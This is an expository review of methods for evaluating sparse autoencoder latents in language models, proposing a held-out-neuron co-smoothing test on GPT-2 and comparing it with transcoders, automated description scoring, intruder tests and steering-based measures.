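No published study appears to have scored the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by hiding some of a language model's units from the encoder and predicting their activity. Researchers have come close by predicting one layer from another, by hiding words from the language model, and by training latents to change smoothly between tokens. The protocol below is therefore a new proposal that adapts co-smoothing to a language model, and it has no results yet.

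### A worked protocol

GPT-2, a small open model from OpenAI, has layers of a convenient size for this example. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. GPT-2's MLP turns a vector of 768 numbers into the activations of 3,072 neurons, then combines these into an output of 768 numbers. The model adds this output to the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The units here are the 3,072 neurons.

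1. Divide a collection of documents into three parts, for training the SAE, fitting the decoder and testing. Keep each document whole, because nearby tokens often have similar activations.
2. Choose 768 neurons at random to hold out, and keep the other 2,304. If two neurons are near-duplicates, put both on the same side of the split.
3. Train an SAE on the held-in neurons alone, for example with 18,432 latents, of which 64 can be active on a token.
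4. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear decoder from the latents to the held-out neurons, using the second set of documents.
5. On the test documents, infer the latents from the held-in neurons and predict the held-out ones.
6. Repeat with other random splits and other starting weights.

In the notation used earlier for SAEs, with $V$ and $\mathbf{c}$ for the new decoder's weights and offsets, the prediction is

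$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{out}} = V\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}$$

Variance explained is a simple replacement for bits per spike, which would not suit these neurons because their activations are not counts. Calculating it separately for each held-out neuron and then averaging gives each neuron equal weight, so a few neurons with huge values cannot determine the result.

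This procedure tests a way of training SAEs. To test an existing SAE trained on all 3,072 neurons, researchers could search, for each token, for the few dictionary directions that best fit the 2,304 visible neurons. Those directions' coordinates for the hidden neurons would then give the prediction. Setting the hidden neurons to zero and running the ordinary encoder would not work, because the encoder would process the zeros as real activations. The search also reduces the basis problem, because it relies on a sparse combination of the dictionary's own directions and has no new decoder that could undo a mixture of latents.

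### Baselines

A score for the SAE alone would mean little. Four other predictors, tested on the same neurons and documents, would help to interpret it.

| Predictor | How it works | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Predicts each held-out neuron's average | Whether the latents predict anything (the mean scores about zero) |
| Direct ridge regression | Linear regression from the 2,304 held-in neurons, with a penalty on large weights | How much a linear method can predict without latents |
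| Principal components | Regression from the first $k$ components of the held-in neurons | Whether sparse latents are better than a standard summary |
| Random dictionary | Same encoder design with untrained directions, and a fitted decoder | How much of the score comes from training the SAE |

The PCA baseline should be run at several values of $k$. With 64 components, PCA gives the decoder as many non-zero numbers per token as the SAE does, but the comparison favours the SAE because which 64 latents are active also carries information. With all 2,304 components, PCA only rotates the data, so its score equals that of direct ridge regression.

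Suppose, with invented numbers, that ridge regression scores 0.60, the SAE 0.55, the random dictionary 0.50 and PCA with 64 components 0.40. The SAE scores well above the mean and PCA, but only 0.05 above the random dictionary, so training it has added little. A researcher who wanted only the predictions would use ridge regression.

The SAE might also reconstruct the held-in neurons well but predict the held-out ones far worse than ridge regression. In that case, its latents would have kept details of individual neurons but lost some of the information the neurons share. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) describes a similar failure as common among models of brain activity.

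### Which units to withhold

MLP neurons are natural units because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such units. Rotating it and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it could change the value of every coordinate without changing the text the model produces. To test an SAE on the residual stream, researchers could rotate the stream's vectors at random, withhold a quarter of the new coordinates, and repeat with other rotations.

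Random rotations might be useful for MLP neurons too, because some latents correspond to single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. In late layers, latents that closely matched one neuron often accounted for about half or more of all latent activity. If the right latent for some concept is a single neuron, withholding that neuron removes the latent. The other neurons could predict the withheld neuron's activity only if they tend to be active in the same contexts, so a low score would show that the neuron is distinctive, not that the SAE is bad. After a random rotation, the held-in coordinates would still contain some of the latent's signal.

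Several studies suggest that units carry much of the same information. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) grouped neurons whose activations were highly correlated, and a survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), puts the resulting estimate of redundant neurons at 85 per cent. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) reports that the two halves of a 768-dimensional vector contain some of the same information about syntax. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that any two sufficiently large random subsets of a layer's neurons represent inputs very similarly.

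*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examined six neurons that together help a model write "an" before a vowel. The researchers removed every possible combination of the six and found that the others could partly make up for the loss of even the strongest neuron. Held-out neurons may therefore be fairly predictable, although neurons that share a function or label need not determine each other's exact values.

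### Which layer and which token

Predicting neurons in the same layer is closest to co-smoothing. Predicting a later layer would measure whether the latents contain what the model uses next, but the prediction would partly be copying, because a later layer's residual stream vector includes everything that earlier layers added. A later MLP's output is a better target. Even then, attention may have brought in information from other tokens, which no latent computed from a single token could supply.

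Predicting activations at a later token resembles the forward prediction task in neuroscience, but it would favour latents for lasting properties, such as the language or topic of a text, over latents for punctuation or single words. A latent for commas could be correct and still help little in predicting activations ten tokens later. The best possible score would also depend on how predictable the text is, since the model has not yet read the words in between. Same-token prediction is therefore the better general test, though later-token prediction suits researchers looking for slowly changing latents.

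### The information limit

Latents computed from the held-in units cannot contain more information about the held-out units than the held-in units do. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality:

$$I(\mathbf{z};\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}}) \le I(\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}};\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{out}})$$

$I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With unlimited data, the best regression from the held-in units would predict the held-out units at least as well as the best regression from the latents. The inequality also applies to brain recordings, and networks that mapped held-in spikes directly to held-out spikes won one of the Neural Latents Benchmark competitions. But recordings are short and noisy, so a good latent variable model can help by pooling weak evidence.

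GPT-2's MLP is an extreme case because all 3,072 neurons are functions of the same 768 numbers. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of those numbers. Before the nonlinear function, any held-out neuron is an exact linear combination of held-in neurons plus a constant, which ordinary regression could learn from about 770 varied tokens. After the nonlinear function, the 2,304 held-in neurons should still be enough in principle to recover the 768 inputs, and from them every held-out neuron. A sufficiently flexible regression could therefore approach a perfect score without any interpretable latents.

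When the decoder is fitted on ample data, the test mainly measures whether the SAE lost information. Reconstruction error on the held-in neurons measures something similar, but it also falls when the SAE captures activity peculiar to one neuron, which doesn't improve held-out prediction.

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show mathematically why that difference can matter. They compare two autoencoders with a single latent. One rebuilds its whole input and the other predicts hidden coordinates from visible ones. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data and $\mathbf{r}$ the latent's direction, the two objectives reward

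$$\text{reconstruction: } \mathbf{r}^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad \text{prediction: } \rho(1-\rho)\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}(\Sigma - \operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of coordinates hidden. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds each unit's own variance, and hiding units removes it from the reward.

For example, suppose two units always share the same value, with variance 1, and a third varies independently with variance 5. The reconstruction reward is 2 for the direction shared by the first two units and 5 for the third unit, so an autoencoder with one latent would use it for the third unit. Without the diagonal, the rewards are 1 and 0, so the latent would represent the shared direction instead.

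Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that when noise levels differ enough between units, predicting hidden coordinates can recover a shared latent that PCA misses, however many samples per dimension PCA is given. They also find that drawing new masks during training reduces the data required. Their theorem covers one latent and random noise, but in a language model, activity specific to one neuron may be important.

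### Whether a few-shot decoder restores the point of the test

The data-processing inequality limits how much information latents can contain, but it doesn't limit how quickly a decoder can learn from them. If researchers fit the decoders on only a few hundred tokens, ridge regression still has to estimate 2,304 weights for each held-out neuron, so well-organised latents could beat it. Few-shot co-smoothing therefore avoids the main objection, because it measures how easy the information is to use.

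But sparse latents have a disadvantage in this test. A decoder can learn a latent's weight only from tokens where the latent is active. With 64 of 18,432 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on about 0.35 per cent of tokens, so 1,000 tokens give only three or four observations of it. They give about 1,000 observations of each principal component, because principal components are non-zero on almost every token.

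Each neuron may also depend on many latents. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on a token. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. About 150 of the sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of what a typical ordinary neuron represented. A few-shot decoder predicting such a neuron from the correct sparse latents would have to learn about 150 weights, but the average latent would be active only about once in 1,000 tokens.

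A few-shot test could therefore rank PCA above a dictionary of correct latents. It would also penalise larger dictionaries. If one SAE has a latent for French and another has separate latents for French news and French fiction, a decoder would have fewer examples of each latent in the second SAE, even if the language model distinguishes the two categories. The test would be most useful for comparing SAEs with the same dictionary size and number of active latents, over a range of sample sizes.

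### Whether crowded features remain recoverable

Withholding units may make it impossible to tell which features are active. In the earlier example of three features in two units, dates and code both give the first unit a value of −0.5, so no encoder could distinguish them if the second unit were hidden.

The theory of compressed sensing describes when this happens in larger systems. It concerns the recovery of a vector with few non-zero entries from a smaller number of measurements, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) applied it to neural networks. To recover $k$ active features out of $m$, the number of units needed is roughly

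$$n \approx C\,k\ln(m/k)$$

The constant $C$ is about 2 for random measurements and the standard recovery method. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the constant out, which gives about 920 units for 100 active features out of a million. The table shows the results for the example layer with and without the constant.

| Features ($m$) | Active ($k$) | Units needed, $C=1$ | Units needed, $C=2$ | Recoverable from 3,072 units ($C=2$) | Recoverable from 2,304 units ($C=2$) |
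|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 691 | 1,382 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 921 | 1,842 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 150 | 1,321 | 2,641 | Yes | No |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 1,703 | 3,407 | No | No |

With a million features and $C=2$, withholding a quarter of the units lowers the largest recoverable number of active features from about 178 to about 128. The objection is therefore serious only if the layer is already close to its limit. Researchers could check this by withholding 5, then 10, then 25 per cent of the units. A sudden drop in the score would suggest that the features had become unrecoverable. The rule assumes that features have random directions, so it does not cover a feature confined to one withheld neuron.

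The same theory shows that a nonlinear method could predict a held-out unit better than ridge regression does. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a linear method would need about 20,000 units to recover the 100 active features, because each feature's direction overlaps slightly with many others. If the million features were independent, equally common and random in direction, two units would typically have a correlation of about 0.001, and ridge regression from 2,304 units would explain only about 0.2 per cent of a held-out unit's variance. A nonlinear method that identified the active features could predict the unit exactly. Real features are not independent, so ridge regression would explain more of the variance, but an SAE could still outperform it without violating the data-processing inequality. The baselines should therefore include a nonlinear regression, such as a small neural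 network.

An SAE may not reach the limit that compressed sensing allows. Its encoder makes one quick calculation per token, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder cannot always recover sparse features that a slower search could. In simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a search using the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. A search using an SAE's dictionary still fell short, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Running the held-out test with both the encoder and a search would help to show whether the encoder or the dictionary caused a low score.

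### Transcoders

Transcoders are the nearest existing method to a held-out test. They have the same form as an SAE, but their encoder receives an MLP's input and their decoder predicts its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

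where $\text{TC}(\mathbf{x})$ is the transcoder's prediction. The encoder never receives the vector that the decoder has to produce, so copying would not help. The output follows entirely from the input, by a calculation that the transcoder is supposed to imitate. In the GPT-2 example, the held-out neurons also follow from the held-in ones in principle, but the model never calculates one group from the other.

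Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse language model to test whether this kind of prediction gives better latents. Each MLP output in that model is a sum of at most 8 known vectors, one for each active neuron. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active at a time, and compared each known vector with the most similar learned one.

| | Normalised squared error | Average cosine similarity to the true vectors |
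|---|---|---|
| SAE (rebuilds the MLP's output) | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder (predicts the output from the input) | 0.010 | 0.709 |

Random directions would score about 0.24 for similarity. The transcoder did better than the SAE, even though the SAE received the answer as its input and could in principle have represented the true vectors exactly. The transcoder's advantage doesn't seem to depend on having the same structure as the MLP it imitates, because it also did better when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active latents or the rule for selecting them so that the structures no longer matched.

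This is the best evidence so far that predicting something the encoder has not seen can produce more accurate latents than reconstruction. But it comes from one small model, and predicting an MLP's output is a different task from predicting withheld neurons.

Results from ordinary language models are less clear. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends switching to transcoders, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that published comparisons disagree about whether transcoders or sparse autoencoders have lower error at a given sparsity. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different starting weights. With dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, the two transcoders in a pair shared about 13,000, and roughly three-quarters of those matched single neurons.

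They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. The latents that matched neurons accounted for nearly all the agreement. The other latents lowered the prediction error, but apparently without following the MLP's calculation. Keeping only the MLP's most active neurons and adding a small trained correction preserved the language model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP's output much less accurately.

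Cross-layer transcoders read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), when researchers replaced all of a model's MLP outputs with these predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

Even an accurate cross-layer prediction can misrepresent the steps in between. If a network computes B from A and then C from B, a cross-layer transcoder can predict C directly from A and leave out B. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy network with known steps, and finds that common sparsity penalties encourage this shortcut because it needs fewer active latents. Single-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a network's computation. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability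 research, describes a toy network that computes absolute values with two neurons, where a transcoder can produce the same outputs by a different mechanism.

### Masked text and prediction over time

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with masking, but they masked tokens instead of units. They replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the training text with "..." before the language model read it. The SAE then received every unit of the resulting activation vectors and reconstructed the same vectors, so it never had to predict a unit it hadn't received.

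They wanted masking to break up words that often occur together, because such words encourage absorption, in which a specific latent sometimes activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for words that begin with S may stay off for "short" because another latent covers that word. On the small model Pythia-160M, with 20 active latents, masking raised the score for avoiding absorption from 86.1 to 88.5 but lowered the variance explained from 72.2 to 71.3 per cent. With more active latents, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Hiding units from the encoder would be an equally simple change to training, and the theory by Medina Moreira and colleagues gives a reason to try it.

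*Priors in Time* (2025) points out that the standard SAE objective treats latents as independent from one token to the next, although topics and speakers persist in real text. Its method splits each activation vector into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a sparse part that carries the new information. The method therefore predicts across time, but it still computes the sparse part from the current vector.

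*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a training loss that encourages some latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. To test the result, the researchers joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. Different latents became active in each part and changed little within it. A few stayed active after their part had ended, perhaps because the language model retained the earlier context. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a span of text. These find properties of the span without requiring latents to be smooth within it. Both methods favour lasting properties, but neither shows that the latents can predict activations the encoder has not received.

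### Brain models and artificial test subjects

Researchers have also fitted SAEs inside models of brain recordings, where a held-out-neuron test would be easy to add. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 192 latents on the 64-dimensional internal vectors of POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice to predict what the animals saw and did. Replacing those vectors with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the model's accuracy at identifying the direction of moving stripes from about 45 per cent to just over 40 per cent (chance is 12.5 per cent). A typical SAE latent responded to about 40 per cent of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90 per cent for a typical coordinate of the original vectors. Removing the latents associated with a property made the model worse at predicting that property.

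Freeman and colleagues did not test whether their latents could predict the activity of held-out neurons. They could do this by hiding some neurons from POYO+, computing the SAE latents from the rest, and fitting a decoder to predict the hidden neurons' activity from those latents. Since POYO+ learned to predict stimuli and behaviour, it may have discarded activity unrelated to either, which the SAE could not restore.

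Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a broader programme in which neuroscientists would apply their usual methods to artificial networks to see which methods lead to correct conclusions. Lindsay lists latent variable models among the suitable methods. A method would get the lowest grade if its results were uninterpretable, a higher one if they suggested a specific experiment, and the highest if that experiment came out as predicted. For example, if an analysis appears to separate the identity of a handwritten digit from the noise in the image, removing the noise components should make the network better at recognising digits.

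For co-smoothing, this would mean choosing latents by their held-out score and then changing them to see whether the network responds as expected. Lindsay recommends deciding in advance which methods and networks to test, and publishing the failures too. Lindsay also notes that most artificial networks have no internal noise, and that how researchers add it could strongly affect the results of methods that depend on it. Co-smoothing does not require noise, but noise is partly why latents can beat direct regression on brain recordings. A comparison of latents with direct regression should therefore use both the network's exact activations and a noisy version of them.

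## Interpretability as judged by people and language models

Latents could predict held-out units well and still make no sense to the people studying the network, so interpretability researchers also ask whether anyone can tell what each latent responds to. They usually collect the passages of text on which a latent is most active and look for one idea they share, such as positions in American football or strings of DNA. Because a dictionary can have millions of latents, language models now do most of this work. One model describes the latent in a sentence, and a second uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other text.

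### Human ratings

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. One of them scored 162 latents and neurons from a small language model without knowing which were which. They divided the activity range of each latent or neuron into 11 equal intervals and drew passages from all of them, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one if a reader sees just the strongest examples. The annotator scored 412 intervals. The scores depended on how confident the annotator was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the passages and the tokens that the latent made more likely.

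The annotator considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about it. The explanations fit passages with weak activity less well than passages with strong activity. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents may point in slightly different directions from the features they should match.

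### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The automated method began with individual neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure, known as simulation scoring:

1. Record a neuron's activations on 50,000 passages.
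2. Show GPT-4 the 20 passages with the strongest activity and ask for a short description.
3. Give a separate copy of GPT-4 the description and some test passages, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly as the activations do. Predictions that are all half the true size also score 1, because correlation ignores scale.

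OpenAI's announcement under the same title reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. The average score in the tenth layer was 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched that layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, and reached an average of 0.718. Researchers can therefore raise the score considerably by choosing directions that are easy to describe, even if the network makes no special use of them.

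In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to SAE latents. Since a latent is inactive on most tokens, they argue that its description should mainly help distinguish text that activates it from text that doesn't. In their detection test, a language model reads the description and several passages, then judges which ones activate the latent. In the fuzzing test, each passage has some words highlighted, and the model judges whether the latent is active on those words. A description that gives the right word but not the right context can do well at fuzzing but worse at detection.

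Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. They also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fitted passages that activated the latents. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. SAEBench scores latents much as detection does, by the fraction of passages that the model classifies correctly.

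### Prediction in opposite directions

Automated scoring is also a form of held-out prediction, because the test passages are not the ones used to write the description. But it predicts a latent's activity from a description, while co-smoothing predicts the activity of units from the latents.

| | Automated interpretability score | Co-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting information | A description of one latent, and the text | All the latents, inferred from held-in units |
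| What the model predicts | Where that latent is active | The activity of held-out units |
| What a failure suggests | The latent has no simple meaning, or the description is poor | The latents lack information that the units share |

A latent can pass the first test and contribute almost nothing to the second. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, imagine an SAE in which most latents each respond to a single pair of words, while a small group of others reconstructs nearly all of the activation vector. The word-pair latents would be very easy to describe. But if one of them is active on one token in 100,000, and activations on those tokens vary as much as on others, it can explain at most about 0.001 per cent of the variance.

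Other latents are probably very good predictors but hard to describe. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, they consistently found a pair of latents with opposite directions that together followed most of the first principal component, but they could not readily interpret the pair. Since the first component accounts for most of the variance in the model's middle layers, the pair would probably do well on any held-out test that used raw squared error.

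Dense latents do not seem to be an accident of training. When Sun and colleagues removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned hardly any dense latents. Some dense latents respond to things that a list of passages doesn't show. One pair closely tracks how uncertain the language model's next-token prediction is. The meaning of another pair seems to depend on the text. In one document its two latents separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another they separated healthcare from a press conference. No single topic description would fit both documents. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

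The two tests also treat mixtures of latents differently. A freely fitted decoder cannot distinguish the French and computer-code latents of the earlier example from their sum and difference, but a person trying to label the sum could. A language model might still give the sum a high score, because it could predict the sum's activity very well from the description "French text or computer code". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores do not account for a description's length. Automated scoring therefore helps to choose between bases only if the descriptions are kept short.

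### From descriptions back to the network

Researchers can combine the two directions by predicting the latents from their descriptions and then using the predictions to reproduce the network's activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with a transcoder for one layer of Pythia-160M. The transcoder had 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token. For every latent, Llama 3 8B used the description and the text to estimate how active the latent should be. The transcoder's decoder turned these estimates into the output of the layer's MLP, and Paulo and Belrose measured how well Pythia then predicted the next token.

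When Paulo and Belrose replaced every latent in this way, Pythia did about as badly as when they set the MLP's output to zero. An SAE gave similar results. The main problem was false positives. On average, a description allowed Llama to reject only about 80 per cent of the cases in which the latent was inactive, which would make it predict some 6,500 active latents per token instead of 32. Even rejecting 99 per cent would leave more than 300. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the estimates to match how often each latent is active, but Llama then missed many of the active ones. A stronger model might do better with the same descriptions.

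Ordinary detection scores hide this problem because the latent is usually active in half of the test passages. Suppose a model using a latent's description correctly classifies 90 per cent of active passages and 90 per cent of inactive ones, for a score of 0.9. If the latent is active in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 ordinary passages include 100 active ones, and the model finds 90 of them. It also wrongly selects 9,990 inactive passages, so fewer than 1 per cent of the passages it selects are active.

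A newer method does not use separate latents. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one language model to describe a whole activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from those words alone. They tested these natural language autoencoders on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The descriptions were readable and informative, but they contained false claims about the text the Claude model had read, and further training did not make such claims less frequent. A description can evidently help rebuild an activation vector without being true. The test is also a form of reconstruction, since the first model receives the entire vector that the second must rebuild.

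### Scoring without descriptions

A low automated score may reflect a bad description of a good latent. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were specific but missed weaker activity, while descriptions written from the whole range of activity were sometimes too broad. In 2024 their research group, EleutherAI, described a latent that was active on a mix of prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The passages showed no clear pattern, but the latent made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. This effect was easy to describe, but a test based on the preceding text would give the latent a low score.

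Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an intruder test to assess latents separately from their descriptions. A person or language model sees five short passages, four that activate the latent to a similar degree and one that doesn't activate it, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. On 56 latents from a small model, people were right 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of the latent's activity. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

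Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The agreement was closer than Paulo and colleagues had found for fuzzing, although in that study the people and the language model did somewhat different tasks. Claude tended to find latents less interpretable than people did, which suggests that its successes did not come from patterns too obscure for people to notice. But the human scores came from Paulo and Belrose themselves, and people who work with SAEs every day may be unusually good at this task.

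In a variation, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so to a different degree. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51 per cent of the time. Many latents therefore seem to mean something different when they are weakly active. This matters more for co-smoothing, where the decoder uses every value of a latent, weak or strong, than for an interpretability score based on clear cases.

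The intruder test avoids the choices involved in writing a description, but it also leaves the researcher without one. A judge can recognise that four passages belong together without knowing what they have in common.

### Latents that miss part of their concept

A latent that is active only on passages about watermelons may still be inactive on many of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by showing GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent and asking for ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages that activate it. They did not include an automated description of the latent, because including one made the new passages less likely to activate it. The descriptions seemed too general.

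Tian and colleagues tested latents from a million-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B on new passages that GPT-4.1-mini wrote to imitate each latent's real examples. Most of the latents had high sensitivity, meaning that a large share of the new passages activated them. But among 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 per cent of the passages that had activated the latent, so poor imitations can't explain most of the failures.

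Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. These averages may be too high, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that activated too rarely to provide 15 examples and latents that often stayed off when the passages were shortened. Together, these made up 79 per cent of the latents they sampled from the largest SAEs.

Detection tests can easily miss such failures because they usually draw the inactive passages at random. Few random passages are about watermelons, so the test seldom includes one that fits the description but doesn't activate the latent. EleutherAI suggested making the test harder by using passages that activate similar latents.

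A test on held-out units might not reveal low sensitivity either. In the earlier example of absorption, the specific latent for "short" may carry the same information about the first letter as the general latent for words beginning with S. The dictionary as a whole would then predict held-out units just as well, but a researcher who used the general latent to find all words beginning with S would miss "short".

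### Averages that ignore frequency

Researchers usually summarise an SAE by the average score of a random sample of its latents. A latent that is active on half of all tokens then counts no more than one that is active on one token in a million. Smith and colleagues propose weighting each latent by how often it is active. If latent $j$ has score $s_j$ and is active on a fraction $p_j$ of tokens, the two averages over $M$ latents are

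$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_j p_j\,s_j}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Suppose an SAE has 9,990 latents that score 0.9 for interpretability and are each active on one token in 10,000, and ten latents that score 0.1 and are each active on half of all tokens. The uniform average is 0.90, but the average weighted by how often each latent is active is 0.23, because about five of the six latents active on a typical token are hard to interpret.

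In Smith and colleagues' comparison of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that most types of SAE became less interpretable as more latents were active on each token. Within an SAE, latents that were active more often also tended to score lower.

Smith and colleagues then added a training penalty on latents that are active too often. The penalty removed most of these latents and tended to improve the weighted score, though it made reconstruction modestly worse. They were unsure whether the SAEs were better, because training might have split each common latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues' evidence that dense latents reflect real structure in the network is another reason to doubt that removing them improves the SAEs. The weighted score still better indicates what a person would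 find when examining an ordinary piece of text.

### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

A latent that people can describe may not be useful for controlling a model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident neuron descriptions had high error rates, and it found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

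Wang, Hu and colleagues made a much larger comparison for SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026). They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench score. To measure usefulness for steering, they took 100 described latents from each SAE and added each latent's direction to the model's activations while it responded to instructions. A language model judged whether the responses expressed the described concept, followed the instruction and were fluent.

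Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE in every pair also steers better, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers worse. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, leaving ties aside. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, but each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, and the second is compatible with no relation.

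Many latents have little effect when amplified, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 on a scale with a maximum of 2. The correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An SAE's overall interpretability score therefore helped little in predicting how well its most effective latents would steer.

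Even the original correlation may overstate the connection between interpretable latents and effective ones. Both tests rely on automated descriptions, so a poor description could both lower a latent's interpretability score and make steering with it look unsuccessful. Nobody has measured the corresponding correlation with held-out prediction.

### Why prediction is not enough

The case for judging interpretability directly is that people have to be able to use the result. Accurate prediction does not ensure that they can, because the weights of a direct regression, or latents in an arbitrary basis, may mean nothing to a researcher.

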